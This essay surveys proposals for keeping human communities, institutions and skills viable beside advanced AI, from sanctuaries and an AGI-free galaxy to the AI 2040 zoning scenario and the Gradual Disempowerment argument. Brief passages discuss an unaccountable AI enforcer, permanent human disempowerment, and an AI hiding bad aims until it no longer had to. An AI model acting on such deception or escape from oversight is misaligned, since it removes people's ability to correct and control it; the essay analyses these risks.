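*Sanctuary for Humans*, a short online essay, suggests walling off the Earth or the whole Solar System for humans forever. The author is mainly worried about the rest of the universe. People may have to decide whether to fill it with biological humans or with something stranger, such as digital minds, and they can't think clearly about that if one answer might mean their own deaths. A guaranteed home for everyone now alive would remove that threat, and it would use one star system out of perhaps a septillion (10²⁴).

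About eight billion people would qualify, so the sanctuary would have enough learners to sustain almost any skill. But the essay does not say whether the guarantee covers their children, whether AI systems could supply goods, or who would guard the wall.

One reader replied that survival and control are different kinds of success, and that a sanctuary secures only survival. A second reader wanted everyone to have a say over a share of the universe. Others objected that many people would have no idea what to do with a galaxy, and that a tiny minority could use its share for things nearly everyone abhors, such as torturing copies of a politician. The second reader answered that general laws could forbid such things, and that people would have an enormous amount of time to become more competent.

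### A galaxy without AI

A writer known as Kh asks for a much stricter separation in *When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world*. "Fooming" is slang for an AI system improving itself very fast, and AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. Under this proposal, everyone alive today could choose to move to a galaxy where AGI is banned. Nothing outside the galaxy could affect the people there, and they probably could not see out. They would wake on a planet as much like pre-AGI Earth as possible, with its institutions rearranged to work without the people who stayed behind.

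Kh wants people to shape their own lives, and fears that even well-meaning AI could change what they value before they have time to think about it. As a test, Kh also asks anyone who trusts a company's AI to improve itself whether the resulting system would leave the galaxy alone for trillions of years. Kh doubts that it would.

The ban would need an enforcer, and Kh accepts that this would probably have to be an AI system that remained more capable than the residents forever. It would have no other role in their lives, but it would decide what counts as AI. For example, it might have to rule on how much machinery people could add to their own brains. The residents would hardly be able to oversee the one AI system that governed them.

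Kh says even 100 people should be able to have such a galaxy. That is fewer than the 140 Polar Inuit, who went without kayaks until migrants reintroduced them. No migrant could reach Kh's galaxy. A much larger group could still lose skills if few surgeons or chip engineers chose to go. Kh suggests AI systems might provide some starting technologies and textbooks. These would help, but the Fogbank team found that good records can omit an essential step.

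Other versions of the plan would end the ban after 100 or 1,000 years, or copy each person so that one copy goes and the other stays. One reader worried that humanity would split up among millions of galaxies according to how much AI each person wanted, and preferred something between isolation and being forced into the future.

### Robot factories in special zones

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, divides up the Earth itself. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development, which delays superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040. Its six authors recommend this plan but do not expect governments to adopt it.

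*The Conservation Ethic in AI 2040* quotes a passage describing a world that, by 2036, contains three kinds of territory. Industrial zones have strip mines and robot factories but no people. Arcologies are tall complexes of homes and shops surrounded by nature. Everything else, about 99% of the world, is a historic or nature preserve that looks much as it did in 2025.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the scenario, explains the zones in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Countries confine AI-driven growth to the zones and monitor one another's zones, because a country that grew much faster than its rivals could crush them, and someone could turn new medical technology into a weapon. The zones also keep enormous factories away from people's homes. Each citizen receives a yearly dividend that rises from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035.

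In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, described life in 2036 and 2037, when only 8% of Americans have jobs. AI systems and robots make goods so cheaply that everyone feels incredibly wealthy. He expects society to change more slowly than technology because people still think at their usual speed. But he expects it to change much faster than it does now because people constantly consult AI assistants that think 100 times faster than they do.

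People in the preserves would therefore risk losing skills through dependence, despite having plenty of contact with one another. Paris could still look as it did in 2025 long after most Parisians had stopped practising a trade.

*The Conservation Ethic in AI 2040* questions whether Paris would look the same. Roofs leak and paths wash away without maintenance, and much of the knowledge this requires is local and has never been digitised. Nature reserves now cover about 18% of the world, and governments are struggling to reach 30% by 2030. The essay also raises the questions of who would decide which neighbourhoods to preserve and what would happen to people who refused to move. If the market decided, the richest communities would probably be the ones preserved.

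One reader replied that more AI would solve the maintenance problem, and that land would not become scarce because AI systems would need no more than 1% of the planet's surface. Another reader thought inhabited places were already much like preserves because zoning laws limit building. These replies address the concern about space better than the concern about local knowledge, which AI systems could learn only if residents cooperated.

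### Trading only with one another

A human economy could also continue without a reserved territory. If AI systems did everything that outsiders wanted, people with nothing to sell to outsiders might go on trading with each other. Supporters of this idea point to the Amish.

The main question is whether people would need a rule against buying from the AI economy. Suppose a lens grinder charges a day's wages for a pair of spectacles and a robot factory charges ten minutes' wages. If local people are poor because they make nothing they can sell to the AI economy, they can't buy the factory's spectacles, so the grinder keeps her customers. If they are richer because they own shares in AI companies or receive a dividend, most will buy the cheaper pair, and the grinder will close unless the community forbids the import.

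The plan also relies on the AI economy to respect people's property. Even if it did, it might be able to earn a hundred times as much from a field as a farmer could, and it would soon outbid farmers who rented their land.

| | *Sanctuary for Humans* | Kh's galaxy | *AI 2040* | Parallel economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Everyone now alive | Anyone now alive who chooses it | Nearly everyone | People the AI economy does not need |
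| Contact with outside | Not stated | None | Tourists and AI assistants | Little or no trade |
| Who makes the goods | Not stated | Residents, perhaps with starting technologies | AI systems and robots | Residents |
| Who guards the border | Not stated | An AI system that enforces the ban | Governments monitor the industrial zones | Nobody specified |
| Return to the frontier | Not stated | Not stated | People already live with AI, but the industrial zones have no human workers | Not stated |

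The missing rules on return matter for oversight as well as for freedom, because a community can give its inspectors experience of the frontier only if it can send people there and get them back.

### Why states and markets serve people

All four arrangements need the AI economy, or whoever controls it, to keep to the agreement. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, gives reasons to doubt that it would, arguing that states, markets and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people.

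People influence institutions openly when they vote or choose what to buy. They also have influence because institutions could not function without them. Healthy, well-educated citizens benefit a government that taxes their wages. A ruler who wants to crush a protest needs soldiers who will obey, and a company needs workers, who can strike or leave.

AI could remove these reasons one at a time, without any AI system seizing power. A company that replaces its staff with cheaper AI systems can undercut one that doesn't. Once enough companies have done this, the government collects more of its revenue from AI and has less to gain from educating people. Companies that grow rich this way can also pay for more lobbying and media to help them resist rules that would slow them down. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people could permanently lose their influence through many such steps that each seemed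 sensible at the time.

They compare the result to states that depend on oil or other natural resources. A government that gets its money from oil wells can neglect its citizens and still pay its army.

Studies disagree about whether income from natural resources weakens democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), followed countries over many decades and found that reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil did begin to hinder democracy around 1980, after governments had taken control of it from foreign companies. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Resource income therefore seems most dangerous where it goes straight to a government that citizens could not already hold to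 account.

But Norway still needs nurses, teachers and soldiers. No oil state has been able to do entirely without its people's work, so the comparison may understate what AI could do.

Some critics of the paper think the problem would disappear if every AI system reliably did what its owner wanted. Owners could ask their systems to warn them when they were losing influence and help them keep it. This would solve part of the problem, but an owner might be unable to act on such a warning alone. If she kept her human staff and her competitors did not, she could go out of business. She would need a law that applied to her competitors too.

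*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a later essay, accepts that people will probably lose control but argues that they could still live well. Being needed can also be dangerous, since people keep animals in factory farms for their usefulness. Advanced AI systems would have no use for people and so no reason to exploit them. Keeping humanity alive and comfortable would take so little of the AIs' resources that even a slight concern for people might be enough.

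Readers objected that a slight concern could easily fall to none. One pointed to how people have treated indigenous peoples and other species. The same reader borrowed an analogy from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, that sparing enough sunlight for the Earth might be as small a sacrifice for an AI system as a few dollars is for a billionaire, but billionaires do not give a few dollars to everyone who wants them. Someone else replied that people do spend some money on endangered species, and that a similar fraction of AI's resources would be enough for humanity.

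Even if the essay is right, the survivors would always lag behind, because they could never get the resources to catch up. They would also have no say in what counted as a comfortable life.

### Inside and outside the border

Much of Kulveit's argument would not apply within a sheltered community that did its own work. In the imagined region of 2060, the council would depend on taxes from lens grinders and farmers, and the police would be their neighbours. If the council ignored the residents, they could stop paying taxes or refuse orders.

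Payments from outside could undo this. Suppose the council raises 90% of its budget from residents, and then the frontier starts paying a large annual fee for mineral rights. If residents' taxes fall to 10% of the budget, the council could ignore most residents without risking much revenue. Officials who control a supply of imported medicine would have similar power. The region could reduce the danger by paying the fee directly to households, so that the council would have to raise the money from them in taxes.

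Imports could also weaken an institution that nobody wanted to abolish. Suppose the region has 60 judges, and residents can take their disputes to a free AI arbitrator across the border. If nine in ten do so, the council can dismiss 54 judges or keep all 60. Six judges would hear enough cases to stay in practice, but a couple of retirements could leave the courts short. If all 60 stayed, each would need ten years to hear as many cases as a judge used to hear in one. The remaining cases might be the hardest and most instructive, but young judges usually learn on easier ones.

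In a community as small as Kh's hundred people, the judge would probably know everyone in court. Appealing to someone independent would be almost impossible.

Kulveit's argument would apply fully to the community's relations with the frontier, which would not need its people as workers, soldiers or customers. The Amish at least sell furniture to their neighbours and can defend themselves in American courts.

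Ownership could give people some leverage. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compares a basic income with a public wealth fund and with giving citizens their own capital. The last two give people more control than an income, because shareholders can vote on what companies do. In an extreme version, each citizen would own particular machines fitted with a kill switch.

A kill switch would be hard for others in the economy to ignore. But its owner would need to know when to use it, which takes the same expertise as inspecting the machine. She might also hesitate to switch off a factory that made her medicine.

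The *AI 2040* scenario has a different safeguard. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander explains that around 2040, once people are very confident that AI systems share their values, they would put AI in charge of what he calls the sovereignty layer of government, including nuclear weapons. People would still make policy, but the AI system controlling the missiles would refuse to help with a coup, taking over the role of the disobedient soldier in Kulveit's argument.

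Soldiers who refuse an order usually have families and neighbours whom it would harm. An AI system would refuse only if its training had worked, and people would have to be certain of this before handing over the weapons. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes that several people, including those who wrote the scenario, would prefer a slower handover. He quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks that people working with AI on this problem are likely to settle on wrong answers. Kokotajlo himself told Rodriguez that an AI system with bad aims might hide them until it no longer had to.

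### Sending people out and training them at home

A sheltered community could do several things to keep its skills, all of which would cost it something.

The region could exchange people with other places. If it sent 200 people a year on three-year stays, 600 would be absent at any time. If a quarter never returned, the region would lose 50 well-trained people a year, or 1,500 over three decades. It might gain newcomers, but probably not from the frontier, where hardly any humans would work. For surgery or lens grinding, the best hosts would be other human communities that still did the work themselves. Kh's galaxy would allow no exchanges.

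Apprenticeships would be cheap for a small craft. If each of the region's thirty lens grinders worked for 30 years, one would retire each year on average. If training took five years, the region would need only five apprentices at a time to replace them. The masters would grind fewer lenses while they taught, and the council would have to pay the apprentices until they could earn a living. It would be harder to persuade a talented 16-year-old to spend five years learning something a machine could do in seconds than to fund the training.

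### Work reserved for people

Apprentices also need real work once they qualify. A community could guarantee it by reserving some jobs for people. Lens grinders with a guaranteed market might charge higher prices and stop trying to improve, so the council could regularly publish comparisons of their lenses with imported ones.

In medicine, reserving work for humans might cause some patients to die. Suppose the region needs 1,000 heart operations a year, and surgeons lose 2% of their patients while the frontier's machines lose 1%. Reserving 200 operations for surgeons would cause about two extra deaths a year. The council could ask for volunteers or reserve only the safest operations, but then the surgeons would get little practice at difficult ones. It would have to decide how many extra deaths to accept so that surgeons could still operate if the machines stopped coming.

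Keeping work for humans would be much less painful in historic buildings and nature reserves. *The Conservation Ethic in AI 2040* suggests that people might do the upkeep, but asks whether they would in effect be paid to carry on with ordinary life. Paying them seems reasonable if the work is real. A mason who repairs a cathedral has to know stone, and anyone can see whether the roof leaks. But the work would preserve masonry and forestry, and the community would still need another way to keep its chemists in practice.

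### Rebuilding and drills

Some skills are needed so rarely that people have to create occasions to use them. Carpenters have rebuilt Japan's Ise shrine roughly every twenty years since 690, apart from a gap of more than a century during civil wars. A carpenter can help as an apprentice at one rebuilding and lead the work at the next. The most recent rebuilding, in 2013, cost more than 50 billion yen. Worshippers and donors support the work for religious reasons, and a council might find it harder to raise money to rebuild a chemical plant that still works.

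Drills would reduce output less. A hospital could work for one week each year without the frontier's medicines, machines or advice, and the staff would find out which tasks they could no longer do. If it postponed all routine treatment that week, it would lose about 2% of its annual output.

They would learn less from a drill if they knew the date, because they could stock up and study beforehand. A surprise drill would be a better test, but a patient could die while a doctor tried to remember how to calculate a dose by hand. The hospital could therefore keep the frontier's supplies in a locked room and open it whenever a patient was in danger. The council could judge how dependent the hospital had become by counting how often the staff had to unlock the room.
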